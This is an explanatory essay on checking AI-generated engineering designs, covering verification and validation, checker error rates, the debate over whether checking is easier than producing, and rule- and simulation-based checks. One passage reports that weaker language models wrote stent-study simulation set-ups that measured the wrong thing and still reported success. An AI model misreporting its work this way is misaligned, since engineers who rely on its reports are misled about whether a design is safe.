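# Can AI check AI-generated engineering designs?

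## What checking an engineering design involves

An engineering design describes a thing precisely enough that other people can build it. It may be a drawing of a bracket, a wiring plan for a circuit board, or the model and documents for a building. Checking a design means finding out, before anyone spends money building the thing, whether it will do its job and stay within its limits. The *specification* is the written statement of that job and those limits.

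People used to write nearly all designs themselves, using software to draw and calculate. AI systems now write some of them. Most of these systems are built on large language models, which produce text or code in response to written requests. Many run as agents, meaning the model can call other programs, read their output and try again. A design's *generator* is the AI system that produces it. A *checker* is anything that passes or rejects the design, whether a rule, a simulation, a test, a proof tool, an AI model or a person. An *AI reviewer* is an AI model used to find flaws in a finished design.

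### What AI systems generate today

Digital chips start as register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually written in Verilog, which describes how data moves through the chip at each tick of its clock. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) had AI agents develop a very simple processor core into one that handles up to three instructions per tick and runs them out of order. The agents wrote the RTL, while a person set the goals and approved the work. RTL specifies a chip's logic but not its physical arrangement, on which speed depends. The timing report from the program that maps the code onto a device showed that one of the agents' changes made a signal arrive 0.291 nanoseconds too late for the intended clock rate. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report that their agent produced the physical layout as well,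 going from a 219-word requirements document to a manufacturing-ready layout file for a whole processor in 12 hours, without human help. A chip must still be manufactured from that file and tested.

*pcbGPT* (King, Kehrberg and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a plain-language request for a circuit board into a schematic, a diagram of the board's components and the connections between their pins. The best of four language models matched the reference circuit on the first attempt in 90% of runs, and in 72% of runs on the hardest tasks. The schematic does not cover the position of the components on the board, the copper tracks between them or the preparation for manufacture. King and colleagues describe it as a draft for an expert to review.

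Computer-aided design (CAD) models describe the shape of mechanical parts. In *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation*, de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà (2026) tested seven language models on 97 written requests for plates, boxes, cylinders and L-shaped brackets. Each model had to fill in a fixed form with the type of part, its dimensions, holes, rounded or bevelled edges and position. A separate program then turned the form into a solid model. The form has no entry for material or for tolerance, the amount by which a finished dimension may differ from the drawing. The blog AI Central describes the same gap in commercial text-to-CAD tools.

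A more ambitious study, *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026), let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra change about 1,650 values in the CAD model of a magnesium stent, a small tube of zigzag struts that a balloon expands inside a blood vessel. Within 15 simulations, GPT-6 Astra lowered the researchers' measure of strain by 32%. People had chosen which values it could change and written the simulation set-up.

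Simulations of this sort use *finite element analysis*, which computes stresses and movements by dividing a structure into many small pieces. AI systems also generate the models for this analysis. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (Geng, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that turn a written description of a building frame into such a model. In 90 of 100 trials, the results were within 1% of those from a model the researchers built by hand. The user must supply the loads, supports and materials. The agents handle only static analysis and cannot model bracing or shear walls, which many buildings need to withstand wind and earthquakes.

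In architecture offices, according to Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), language models draft sections of specifications, summarise building codes and prepare replies to requests for information. Working with building models is harder for them. *BIBIMBAP* (Kujat, Nithyanantham and colleagues, 2026) set 100 tasks that required a language model to query or edit a building model. The best result was 50.2%, and the language models often failed to preserve constraints. *A Building as a Repository* (Kuklev, 2026) offers a language in which agents can write a building as a program. It demonstrates this with a 60-storey tower that consists only of 60 floor slabs and 720 columns.

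Gaps like these are easy to overlook in a model that looks finished. In *The Intelligent Workflow*, a paper based on a year of interviews with engineers, researchers and founders, Grosser (2025) warns of "plausible but invalid designs", which are shapes that meet every visible constraint but violate a hidden one, such as resistance to fatigue.

### From specification to approval

In a hypothetical circuit board that measures temperature, the microcontroller, a computer on one chip, sends signals at 3.3 volts, but the sensor's inputs are designed for 1.8 volts. Dumont, Herbert and colleagues (2026) write in *DRCY* that the same mismatch can damage a component or cause a silent malfunction.

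An engineer first writes the specification, which states what the board must measure, how accurately, and for how long on one battery. The people who know what the board is for are the natural ones to check the specification. A generator then draws the schematic. In pcbGPT, software first confirms that the circuit description runs and follows fixed structural rules, and then an AI reviewer judges whether the circuit plausibly does what was requested.

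The next step is an electrical rule check, in which a program looks for unconnected pins, short circuits and similar faults. It misses the voltage mismatch because the connection itself is complete. A circuit simulation could expose the mismatch if someone had modeled both components and thought to test that signal, but King and colleagues point out that usable models of microcontrollers and sensors are often missing. The remaining check is the design review, in which an engineer compares each connection with the datasheets, the manufacturers' documents for the components. A reviewer who reads the right page will see the mismatch, but a moderately complex board has hundreds of components, and a single datasheet can exceed 100 pages.

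An engineer or a program also has to lay out the board. A design rule check compares the widths of the copper tracks, the gaps between them and the sizes of the drilled holes with set limits. A named, accountable person then releases the design for use, a step called *approval*. The factory makes the first boards, and bench tests reveal some of the errors everyone has missed.

Other fields follow much the same order with different checkers. Itoh and Kadomoto checked their processor with a lint program, which scans code for suspicious constructs, and a set of targeted tests. The tests compared the result of every completed instruction with that of a Python reference model, which served as an *oracle*, a trusted source of the right answer. Chip designers can also use *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a model of the design has a stated property for every allowed input, whereas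 a test usually tries only some inputs.

After architects and engineers prepare a building design, city staff review it before granting a permit. Sequeira, in *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*, reports that Denver accepts about 37% of applications in the first round and hopes to reach 80% with an AI tool. Much of what such tools catch is missing or incomplete information, and finding it is very different from determining whether a beam will hold. City officials say human reviewers will still make the final decisions.

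### Verification and validation

*Verification* means checking that a design meets its specification. *Validation* means checking that the specification describes what people need and that the models behind the calculations describe what happens in the world. Even a simple bracket design can pass verification and fail validation.

Suppose that the specification sets a load of 500 newtons, roughly the weight of 50 kilograms, at the end of a flat steel arm that sticks out 100 mm from a wall. The arm is 40 mm wide and 6 mm thick, and the steel bends permanently at a stress of 250 megapascals. The highest stress in such an arm is

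σ = 6FL / (bt²)

where F is the load, L the length, b the width and t the thickness. At 500 newtons this gives 208 megapascals, which is acceptable. The workshop makes the part exactly to its drawing, from the right steel. Then somebody hangs an 80-kilogram pump on it. The load is about 785 newtons, the stress reaches 327 megapascals, and the arm bends. Measuring the part against its drawing could not have prevented this, because the wrong number stood in the specification.

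The same thing could happen with an AI-generated model, such as the building frames of Geng and colleagues. In some failed trials, the agents left out loads or added loads that were not in the description. Verification exposed these errors by comparing the agents' model with the hand-built one. If the description itself had given too small a wind load, the hand-built model would have contained the same error and the two would have agreed.

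Simulations themselves need to be validated. When Starostina and colleagues had language models write the simulation set-up for a bar with a known best shape, the weakest models accepted set-ups that ran properly but measured the wrong thing, and reported success. A person therefore wrote the set-up for the stent. That set-up covers only the stent's expansion, so a colleague ran one of the earlier AI designs through a separate, more detailed simulation that includes crimping and damage to the metal. In that simulation, the design showed 14% less strain than the original. This is good evidence that the gain does not depend on one simplified simulation, but neither simulation is a test of a metal stent.

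Kuklev makes a similar distinction for building models, where software tends to merge several claims into one report of success. A compiler can establish that the program is valid, and the modelling application can confirm that it has created the elements as specified. An independent judge must separately assess whether the building satisfies the intent. Kuklev does not claim that a program that passes the software checks describes a good building.

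### Missed flaws and false alarms

A checker can pass a flawed design or reject a sound one. Its *missed-flaw rate* is the share of flawed designs that it passes, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound designs that it rejects. (Some papers write "false acceptance" and "false rejection".) Here are invented results for 100 designs, 20 of them flawed:

| | Checker passes | Checker rejects | Total |
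|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed designs | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Sound designs | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| All designs | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The checker misses 4 of the 20 flawed designs, a missed-flaw rate of 20%, and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. A builder may care more about the share of passed designs that are flawed, which is 4 out of 76, or about 5%. That share would rise if the generator produced a higher proportion of flawed designs, even if both of the checker's rates stayed the same.

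The missed-flaw rate and the false-alarm rate mean little separately. A checker that rejects every design has a missed-flaw rate of 0%, but it leaves nothing to build. One that passes every design never raises a false alarm and would judge 80 of these 100 designs correctly, even though it catches no flaws.

King and colleagues report enough data to calculate both rates for a real checker. A program compared 400 generated schematics with reference circuits, and a human expert judged the same schematics. The expert found that 115 did not work. The program passed none of those, a missed-flaw rate of 0%, and rejected 10 of the 285 working ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. Both rates are excellent, but the program relied on having correct circuits for comparison, and an engineer who already has a correct circuit has little need to generate one.

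Measuring the missed-flaw rate without a reference requires designs with known faults, which engineers can make. A *mutant* is a copy of a design with one small deliberate fault. If a mutant passes the tests, the tests have missed the fault. The same method works for AI and human reviewers.

A second checker may add less than its own error rate suggests, because two checkers can make *correlated errors*, meaning that they tend to make errors on the same designs. The checker in the table misses 4 flawed designs. A second checker that also misses 20% of flawed designs would, on average, pass fewer than one of those 4 if its errors were unrelated to the first checker's, and all 4 if it made the same errors. A similar worry arises when a reviewer resembles the generator, as in the pcbGPT experiments, where the same language model drew each circuit and reviewed it.

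### The cost of finding a flaw late

Suppose that the reviewer of the temperature board overlooks the 1.8-volt input and the factory makes the boards. Someone then has to correct the schematic, change the layout, order another manufacturing run and test the result. Dumont and colleagues put the cost of remaking a board at tens of thousands of dollars and the delay at weeks to months, though they have an interest in these figures because they work for AllSpice, which sells an AI review tool. By contrast, a software team that finds a mistake after release can often send out a patch without manufacturing anything.

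The difference is whether the design has already become a physical object that is hard to change. Itoh and Kadomoto ran their processor on an FPGA, a chip that its users can reconfigure. One change reduced the clock ticks needed for 10 rounds of a benchmark but raised them by almost 10% over 8,000 rounds. An agent rejected the change after two runs on the board. Fully evaluating the final design on the FPGA, including mapping the code onto the chip, took about 25 minutes. If they had found the problem only after manufacturing the processor as a chip, they would have had to accept a slower processor or make another one.

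Flaws need to be found before a design is approved, and the person who approves it is also responsible for any that the checks missed. Legal 500 explains that in architecture, the seal on a document is a licensed individual's personal attestation. For AI-generated designs, the question is which flaws automatic checks can find, how reliably they find them, and who is responsible for the rest.

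## Deciding which claims about a design can be checked

Someone who calls a design good is making many separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. Suppose a wood chipper manufacturer asks an AI system to design a steel bracket to hold a 20-kilogram oil tank on the side of its machine, and the system returns a CAD model and a drawing. Anyone who calls this bracket good is claiming at least that it fits the bolts on the frame, carries the weight of the tank, survives twenty years of vibration and rain, allows a mechanic to repair it, and suits the chipper's users.

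For each claim, an engineer can ask what result would settle it, how much that result would cost and how long it would take to get. A program can compare the bracket's holes with the drawing of the frame in about a second. A claim that the bracket will withstand twenty years of rain takes twenty years to check, unless someone finds a faster test and has reason to trust it. Before anyone can check that a mechanic can repair the bracket, someone has to specify the repair and the tools the mechanic has.

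These answers matter more when an AI system drew the bracket. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a post on John D. Cook's blog, points out that generative AI's unreliability may be acceptable if verifying an answer is far easier than producing it. A company that needs a week to draw a bracket and an hour to check one can throw away several bad AI drafts and still save time, but it saves none if checking also takes a week.

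### Why checking often looks easier

Cook's blog gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. Computer scientists generalize this idea with two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, but most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, and that some answers are therefore easy to confirm but hard to find.

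Designs are often harder to find than to check. If a generator can include or leave out each of 30 ribs in a bracket, the bracket has more than a billion possible versions (2³⁰). Finding one that weighs under a kilogram and stays below a stress limit may take a great many attempts, but checking a given version takes one weight calculation and one stress calculation. One calculation cannot show that no lighter version would stay below the stress limit, because that claim also depends on the other versions.

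In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formalize the popular belief that discovering true statements about a program is harder than checking statements somebody supplies, and they show that it holds in their model. They also prove a version of Rice's theorem, a classic result that no program can answer every non-trivial question about the behaviour of every program. The theorem limits checking as well as discovery, so even checking is not always possible.

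In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike gives an everyday example. A shopper can work out which smartphone they prefer much more easily than they could build one. Leike accepts exceptions such as encryption, where scrambling a message is far easier than breaking the code, but he doubts that they apply to the tasks people care about.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, connects ease of checking with what AI systems learn to do. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI on it, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He lists five conditions:

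1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Verifying a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through verification at the same time.
4. The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Solutions can be ranked by how good they are, rather than only passed or failed.

The claim that the bracket carries the tank comes close to meeting all of these criteria. Engineers agree on what it means for steel to bend permanently, a stress calculation for a simple part is quick, and a company can run thousands in parallel and rank designs by the calculated stress. How closely that stress reflects the strength of the real bracket depends on the loads and supports that someone entered. The twenty-year claim takes too long to check directly, and any faster test will track the real quality less closely.

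Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, takes nearly the same view in *Verifiability*. An AI system can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts and receive an automatic score. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) describes a similar cycle outside training, in which an agent keeps generating and verifying until the result is satisfactory. An AI system can run and score a stress simulation many times, but it can't do the same with a bracket that rusts for six years on a customer's machine.

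The evidence for the verifier's law is weaker than its name suggests. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have so far solved most of them. He also says it would be hard for a benchmark that failed the first four conditions to become popular. There have therefore been few hard-to-check tasks on which the law could have failed. Still, many researchers accept the mechanism behind it, which is that training favours tasks where good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart. According to *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, this is the standard explanation for the uneven abilities of language models.

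Even if the law is true, it only predicts what AI systems will learn, so an engineer can't use it alone to decide whether to build a particular bracket. It can help the engineer decide where to look for flaws. A generator trained against a stress simulation has probably become good at keeping stresses low, but it hasn't been trained to leave room for a spanner.

Wei thinks checking an answer can take as much work as producing it, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. He adds that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition. In a workshop, the equivalent is a steel plate with four pins positioned like the frame's bolts.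 Somebody has to make the plate accurately, but then a worker can test each bracket in seconds by pushing it onto the pins.

One of Wei's examples shows the weak point in the argument. He writes that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but not whether a stranger can read users' private messages, which is also part of whether the site works.

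### Wentworth's objection

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's disagreement with AI safety researcher Paul Christiano centres on hidden flaws like these. Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) is about whether people could delegate AI safety research to AI systems and check the results. As Wentworth reads him, Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to check. Wentworth thinks they often aren't, and he uses ordinary products to explain why.

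Wentworth objects that the argument from P and NP draws its examples only from NP, which is roughly the set of problems whose solutions are easy to check. He holds that most real-world problems lie outside NP.

Wentworth has also argued that a checker may have to cover every possible input, while a producer needs only one output that works. For example, it is trivial to write a computer program that eventually stops, since a single line that prints a word will do, but no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A commenter on Wentworth's post points out that someone who generates a solution can stay within the part of the subject that they understand well.

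An engineer who is unsure about the bracket can draw a plain steel plate twice as thick as it needs to be, but one who checks brackets from an AI system may receive a web of curved struts for which no handbook has a formula. A claim about a single design can also be a claim about every condition the design will face. "The bracket never cracks" is false if the bracket cracks under even one combination of engine speed, temperature and loose bolt that the chipper ever meets. For some digital circuits, formal verification can cover all the allowed inputs at once, but nobody has a complete list of the conditions a wood chipper will meet.

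Wentworth expects that if he thoroughly researched a random possession, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Because buyers do not notice the flaw, it does not affect what they buy, and the manufacturer has no reason to spend money on removing it. In his clearest example, his chair, desk and screen put his head at an awkward angle, he adjusts without thinking, and his neck hurts hours later, when the cause is no longer obvious. He thinks it is usually simple to outsource making an object that has the easy-to-check properties, but those properties seldom include everything that matters.

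The mechanism is plausible, and it applies to the chipper, whose buyers compare price and power and never look at the bracket. It is unclear how common such flaws are. Wentworth gives no count, and he admits that testing his view would take a lot of work because it consists of weak claims about many things. One commenter reports the opposite experience, that learning more about popular products mostly reveals good ideas the commenter had missed.

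Wentworth argues that a single property can prevent people from safely handing over a task if it is both necessary and hard to check, so his argument does not require hidden flaws to be everywhere. He is writing about the safety of AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to a bracket that passes every check on its shape and strength, then fails in its third year and drops the tank it holds.

### Replies to the objection

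A checker can reject any design it cannot analyse, so it does not need to be able to judge every possible design. If the web of curved struts is too hard to analyse, the engineer can send it back and ask for a flat plate. The impossibility result about programs that stop rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a useful checker can accept only the programs that obviously stop and reject the rest. Such a checker will reject more good designs, but this may matter little with an AI generator, because another draft takes little effort to produce.

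Rejection protects against a bad design only when the checker doubts it. A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that outputs that leave a reviewer unsure are not very dangerous, because the reviewer can ask for an explanation, and that the greater danger is confidently accepting an output while overlooking something. The commenter believes that a good reviewer seldom makes that mistake, but offers no measurement. An engineer who has never seen steel crack from a rust pit has no reason to send the bracket drawing back.

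The checker can also ask the generator for evidence. A stress calculation supplied with a bracket may be much easier to check than the bracket alone. Wentworth objects that evidence rests on assumptions, which somebody also has to check. If an AI system gave him a proof that a certain refrigerator was the best one for him, he could not tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about what he values. He also argues that describing the software he wants from a contractor precisely enough for a proof tool can take as much work as writing the software.

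Other commenters reject the standard by which Wentworth judges his household goods. One says the original claim was that checking is easier than producing, and that Wentworth has replaced it with the claim that checking is easy. This commenter doesn't much care about a refrigerator's hidden faults unless making a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another observes that sitting in a chair to find out whether it is comfortable takes less work than building one. This seems right for somebody deciding whether to buy a chair. It helps less when a hidden fault can injure somebody, because the risk of injury then matters much more than the effort of making another bracket.

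The refrigerator example also mixes two kinds of difficulty. Another commenter on Wentworth's post notes that some mathematical problems have an exact statement and a known method of solution, but the method would take far too long. More computing power would help with those problems. It would not help to choose the best refrigerator, because that problem has no exact statement and the shopper first has to work out what they want.

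### Four ways a claim can be hard to check

Some claims are hard to check only because testing them is expensive. To find out how much weight the bracket can hold, the workshop has to load several brackets until they break, which costs money and uses up steel but gives a result few people would dispute. Automation is more likely to help with these claims than with other hard ones, because cheaper simulations and test machines directly reduce the cost.

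Other claims can take years to check. A commenter on Wentworth's post lists zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil among the ideas whose faults became clear only after people had built and sold the products, in some cases decades later. Engineers can sometimes run a shorter, harsher test instead, but they then have to know how its results relate to long-term use. Even after a product fails, the cause may be unclear. Wentworth imagines an expensive product, built only once, that works only if all 100 of its workers do their part correctly. When it fails, the worker who made one small connector cannot tell whether that part was at fault. Similarly, if a bracket cracks on a ten-year-old chipper, the cause could be the design, a bad weld or an owner who hung a toolbox from it.

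A claim is disputed when people have the same facts but judge them differently. The chipper's manufacturer may call the bracket repairable because a dealer can replace it in two hours, while a farmer who wants to weld it in a field may disagree. Further measurement will not settle this. Someone with the authority has to choose a standard, and that standard should be written into the specification.

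Claims can also be poorly defined. The essay *benchmarking real work* calls a task fuzzy if it is hard to evaluate, which can happen because the goal is unclear or because the goal is clear but hard to check. An unclear goal should be clarified before any testing. If a company asks only for a "durable" bracket, for example, the engineer should ask about hours of use, weather and maintenance before starting a year of tests. Once the claim is clear, checking it may be easy, or it may be slow or expensive.

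### The bracket, claim by claim

The table sorts the five claims about the oil-tank bracket. The costs and delays are rough guesses for a small manufacturer.

| Claim | Available check | Cost | Delay | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It fits the bolts | A program compares the holes with the frame's drawing, and a worker tries a plastic copy on a real frame | Under $100 | Seconds for the program, a day for the copy | Whether other frames match their drawing |
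| It carries the static load | An engineer calculates the stress, then hangs three times the tank's weight from a sample | A few hundred dollars | About a week | Whether later batches of steel are as strong, and whether 20 kilograms is the right figure |
| It survives twenty years of vibration and corrosion | Engineers estimate its life, shake samples hard and expose them to salt fog | Tens of thousands of dollars | Months for the tests, twenty years for the full answer | How the tests relate to years outdoors, and how customers' machines really vibrate |
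| It can be repaired | A mechanic replaces it on a prototype with a stated set of tools | An afternoon's wages | Days, once a prototype exists | Whether the bolts will still turn after ten years of rust |
| It suits the user's real need | The company interviews users and lends some of them a prototype | Several thousand dollars | Weeks to a season | What other users need, and how needs will change |

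The bolt holes are closest to the ideal case. The bolts are 10 mm thick and screw into threaded holes in the frame. The bracket's holes are 11 mm wide, which leaves half a millimetre of clearance on each side of a centred bolt. If a hole in the bracket is out of line with the matching hole in the frame by more than that, the bolt will not go in. A program can check this for every hole, and a mistake does little harm because the worker who assembles the first machine will notice it immediately.

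The twenty-year claim is much harder, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose that the engine shakes the bracket 50 times a second and that the chipper runs for 500 hours a year. The bracket then goes through 90 million cycles a year and 1.8 billion in twenty years. A machine that shook a sample at the same rate, day and night, would need 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. Engineers shorten such tests by shaking harder, using a rule of the form

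N = C / Sᵐ

where N is the number of cycles before the metal cracks, S is the size of the stress in each cycle, and C and m are constants that depend on the material and the type of joint. If the test raises the stress by half and m is 5, the bracket's life shrinks by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and 55 days of shaking stand for twenty years. If m is really 3, the same 55 days stand for less than nine. The sample could pass in either case, and the test report would look the same.

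Corrosion adds a further difficulty because rust pits can start cracks. A bracket may pass a vibration test when new and a salt-fog test while stationary, but fail when it rusts and vibrates at the same time.

An engineer can divide the twenty-year claim again and quickly check whether the calculated stress at the weld stays below a set limit and whether the zinc coating is thick enough. These checks support the larger claim only as far as the theory connecting them with twenty years of use is sound. Changing the design may be more reliable. If the engineer puts the bracket where the operator can see it and adds a steel strap that would hold the tank if the bracket broke, the engineer has to show that the strap holds and that an operator would notice a crack, rather than that the bracket will never crack. The workshop can test both within days by sawing through a bracket.

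### When checking is the cheaper job

Wei and Leike are right about the bolt holes and the static load. The specification gives a number, the check takes hours rather than years, and a missed flaw would probably show up early and at little cost. Many claims about engineering designs are like this, and for these it makes sense to let an AI system produce drafts until one passes. Wentworth is right about the twenty-year claim, which has to be true even though a flaw would take years to show and the buyer couldn't see it. He is also right about repairability until someone defines it, after which Wei's and Leike's view applies. Their view never fully applies to whether a design meets the user's real need.

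The commenters' comparison with the cost of making something better can settle some of the cases in between, provided that it includes the cost of failure. Let D be the cost of designing the bracket by hand, K the cost of generating and checking an AI draft, q the extra probability that the AI draft goes into use with a serious flaw, and L the loss if it does. The AI draft is worth using when

D − K > qL

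If the hand design costs $800 and the checked AI draft costs $200, the AI draft saves $600. If the worst outcome is spilled oil and a lost day's work, at $5,000, the AI draft still saves money on average as long as q is below 12%, and a company could find out whether q is that low after a few dozen brackets. If the tank could fall on somebody and L is $1 million, q has to stay below 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700, and the company could not establish that from a few dozen brackets.

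## Checking with rules, calculations and simulation

A computer can run some checks without human judgement. A rule compares a feature of the design with a fixed limit, a calculation uses a formula to find one quantity, and a simulation computes how a whole model behaves. These checks cost so little that a company can run them on every draft an AI system produces. Each gives a definite answer to a narrow question, but the answer can mislead if the question is poorly chosen or the input numbers are wrong.

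### Rules for circuits and circuit boards

An electrical rule check uses the type that the component library gives each pin, such as input, output or power supply, and a table of which types may share a wire. The program reports an error if two outputs drive the same wire, or if a chip's supply pin has no source of power. It doesn't calculate voltages. If a pin has the wrong type in the library, the program can accept a bad connection to that pin or reject a good one.

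A design rule check compares distances on the board layout with limits based on what the factory can make reliably. If the minimum gap is 0.15 mm, a gap of 0.2 mm passes. That is plenty between two 3.3-volt tracks but dangerous between a 3.3-volt track and one at mains voltage. The program will flag the dangerous gap only if somebody has marked the mains tracks and set a larger spacing for them.

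Values cause trouble too. A voltage regulator is a chip that holds its output at a level set by two resistors. For one such chip,

output = 0.8 V × (1 + R1/R2)

where 0.8 V is the chip's internal reference voltage, R1 runs from the output to the chip's feedback pin, and R2 runs from that pin to ground. With R1 = 31.6 kΩ and R2 = 10 kΩ, the output is 3.33 V, which suits a 3.3-volt microcontroller. If the generator swaps the two values, the output is 1.05 V and the microcontroller won't start. Both schematics contain the same parts with the same connections, so both pass a connectivity check.

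An engineer who has thought of this fault can write a rule for it. The program would read both resistor values, apply the formula and compare the result with the voltage in the specification. It would also need the reference voltage of the exact chip, because the correct pair of resistors gives only 2.50 V with a regulator whose reference is 0.6 V. The engineer would need separate rules to check whether the regulator can supply enough current and get rid of its heat.

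*PCBSchemaGen* (Zou, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a much more extensive set of rules to check AI-generated schematics. The checker starts with basic electrical rules, such as not connecting power directly to ground. Further layers test whether connected pins have compatible roles, whether each chip has the supporting parts its type needs, whether the circuit contains the expected arrangement of parts, and whether power circuits follow some special rules. A language model extracts the pin roles from manufacturers' datasheets, and people spot-check the results.

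The electrical rules alone passed 98.3% of attempts at easy tasks and 84.9% at harder ones. Adding the extra layers lowered those rates to 88.1% and 72.4%, a drop that Zou and colleagues attribute to faults the electrical rules miss. But as the paper describes them, all five layers examine pins, connections and arrangements. None compares a resistor's value with the voltage it is supposed to produce, so the swapped regulator would probably pass.

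To measure the checker's errors, an engineer with more than ten years' experience judged 300 schematics without seeing the checker's verdicts. The engineer found 156 faulty and 144 sound. The checker had passed 10 of the faulty schematics (6.4%) and rejected 4 of the sound ones (2.8%). These are good results for a checker that doesn't need a correct circuit to compare with, unlike the comparison program in the pcbGPT study.

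### Rules from the building code

Building codes are harder to turn into rules that software can apply because they are written for people. The US Department of Energy has done this for some energy requirements in a program called COMcheck. *Automatic Building Code Review* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) connects COMcheck to a language model. An AI agent collects the facts about a building, puts them into the format COMcheck requires and runs COMcheck to see whether the building complies. Where COMcheck has no suitable rule, a language model looks up passages of the code and interprets them.

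The researchers used both routes to work out how much lighting power the 2022 edition of ASHRAE 90.1, an American energy standard, allows in a 500-square-metre bank. The COMcheck route consistently gave the correct answer, 3,019 watts. Language models answering on their own, or with the text of the standard to search, gave figures from 3,019 to 7,585 watts, the highest being about two and a half times the limit. Some had used an appendix on rating a building's performance instead of the table of design limits.

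COMcheck always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and that answer follows the rules as its programmers encoded them. It can't guarantee that the inputs are right, because a language model still prepares them. Wan and colleagues point out that converting between units can cause errors. The standard has metric and imperial versions, and a threshold of 25,000 square feet in one appears as 2,300 square metres in the other, although the exact conversion is about 2,323. A building of 2,310 square metres is above the metric threshold, but the agent would convert its area to 24,865 square feet, which is below the imperial one. COMcheck could then apply the wrong rule even though it was working correctly.

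The language-model route can handle any clause that someone supplies, including vague ones, and it can quote the passages it used, which helps a person check the answer. The answer may still be wrong, and asking again may produce a different one. The comparison used only one question, so it can't give an error rate for either route, but it shows how a plausible answer can come from the wrong table.

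A language model can also write the checking program instead of judging each building itself. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tried this with ten rules from Singapore. For each rule, experts rewrote the regulation as plain steps and labelled the parts of a sample building model with the correct verdicts. AI agents then wrote a program, ran it and revised it, stopping early if its verdicts matched the experts' exactly. People can read the finished program before using it on a real building, and it treats every building the same way. Because experts supplied the labels, the method does not rely on agents to write trustworthy tests.

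On a second set of building models, the programs agreed with the experts on an average of 85% of elements across four language models, compared with 47% for the simplest method. GPT-5.5 wrote the best programs, which reached about 98%. Overlooked elements counted as errors, which is sensible because a checker can't reject a staircase it never finds. But the score combines missed flaws with false alarms, so a city could not use it to predict how many forbidden staircases would be approved.

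Anand and colleagues also let the programs give results other than pass or fail. A program can report that the building model is incomplete or that a person must look at an element, for example because a staircase has an ambiguous shape. This is better than requiring a pass or fail from a rule that doesn't fit. Even a minimum size for a parking space can have several plausible readings, depending on how the designer drew the space and where the program measures it.

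### Solver, model and result

Rules that depend on how a structure bends or how much stress it carries can be checked only after a simulation. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking of a finite element analysis into three layers.

Luo and colleagues tested their solver, the program that does the arithmetic, on ten standard cases, and it passed all of them. Its answers had to be within 1% of those from textbook formulas for simple beams, and within 2% or 3% of a separate program's answers for most of the more complicated structures.

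The solver receives a description of the structure, called the model. Before each analysis, software checks that the model contains points to calculate, at least one support and a load. It then displays a drawing of the structure with its dimensions for the user to confirm.

Software compares the solver's result with limits from the building code. For example, a cantilever, a beam held at only one end, may bend by no more than its length divided by 200.

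Take a solid square steel cantilever, 50 mm on a side, with a load of 1,000 newtons at its free end. The end moves down by

δ = FL³ / (3EI), with I = b⁴/12

where F is the load, L the length, b the side of the square and E the stiffness of steel, 200 gigapascals. The beam is really 2 m long, but suppose that an AI system misreads the description and enters 1 m.

| | As read, 1 m | True length, 2 m |
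|---|---|---|
| Movement at the end | 3.2 mm | 25.6 mm |
| Limit (length / 200) | 5 mm | 10 mm |
| Share of the limit used | 64% | 256% |
| Highest stress | 48 MPa | 96 MPa |
| Verdict on bending | Pass | Fail |

The solver's results were correct both times. Doubling the beam's length doubles the allowed movement but multiplies the actual movement by eight, so a beam that was well within the limit now far exceeds it. Checking the stress would not reveal this failure, because 96 megapascals is still far below the 250 at which an ordinary steel bends permanently.

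The automatic model checks would not catch the mistake either, because a 1 m beam has points, a support and a load, just as a 2 m beam does. The user might notice the wrong length in the picture, but Luo and colleagues used a script in place of the user, so their experiments do not measure how often people notice.

Comparing the model with something outside the simulation would be a better safeguard. The true beam weighs about 39 kilograms and the misread one about 20, so a program that compares the masses in the finite element and CAD models would catch the error, unless the CAD model came from the same misreading.

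### Simulations that run and are wrong

AI-generated models often contain errors like this. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 language models on writing simulations of moving mechanical systems from text descriptions. The main test used 50 tasks, including pendulums, simple vehicles and a robot arm, each with 20 random sets of parameters. Experts had written a correct simulation for every task, and software compared its connections, physical properties and computed motion with those of the AI-generated one.

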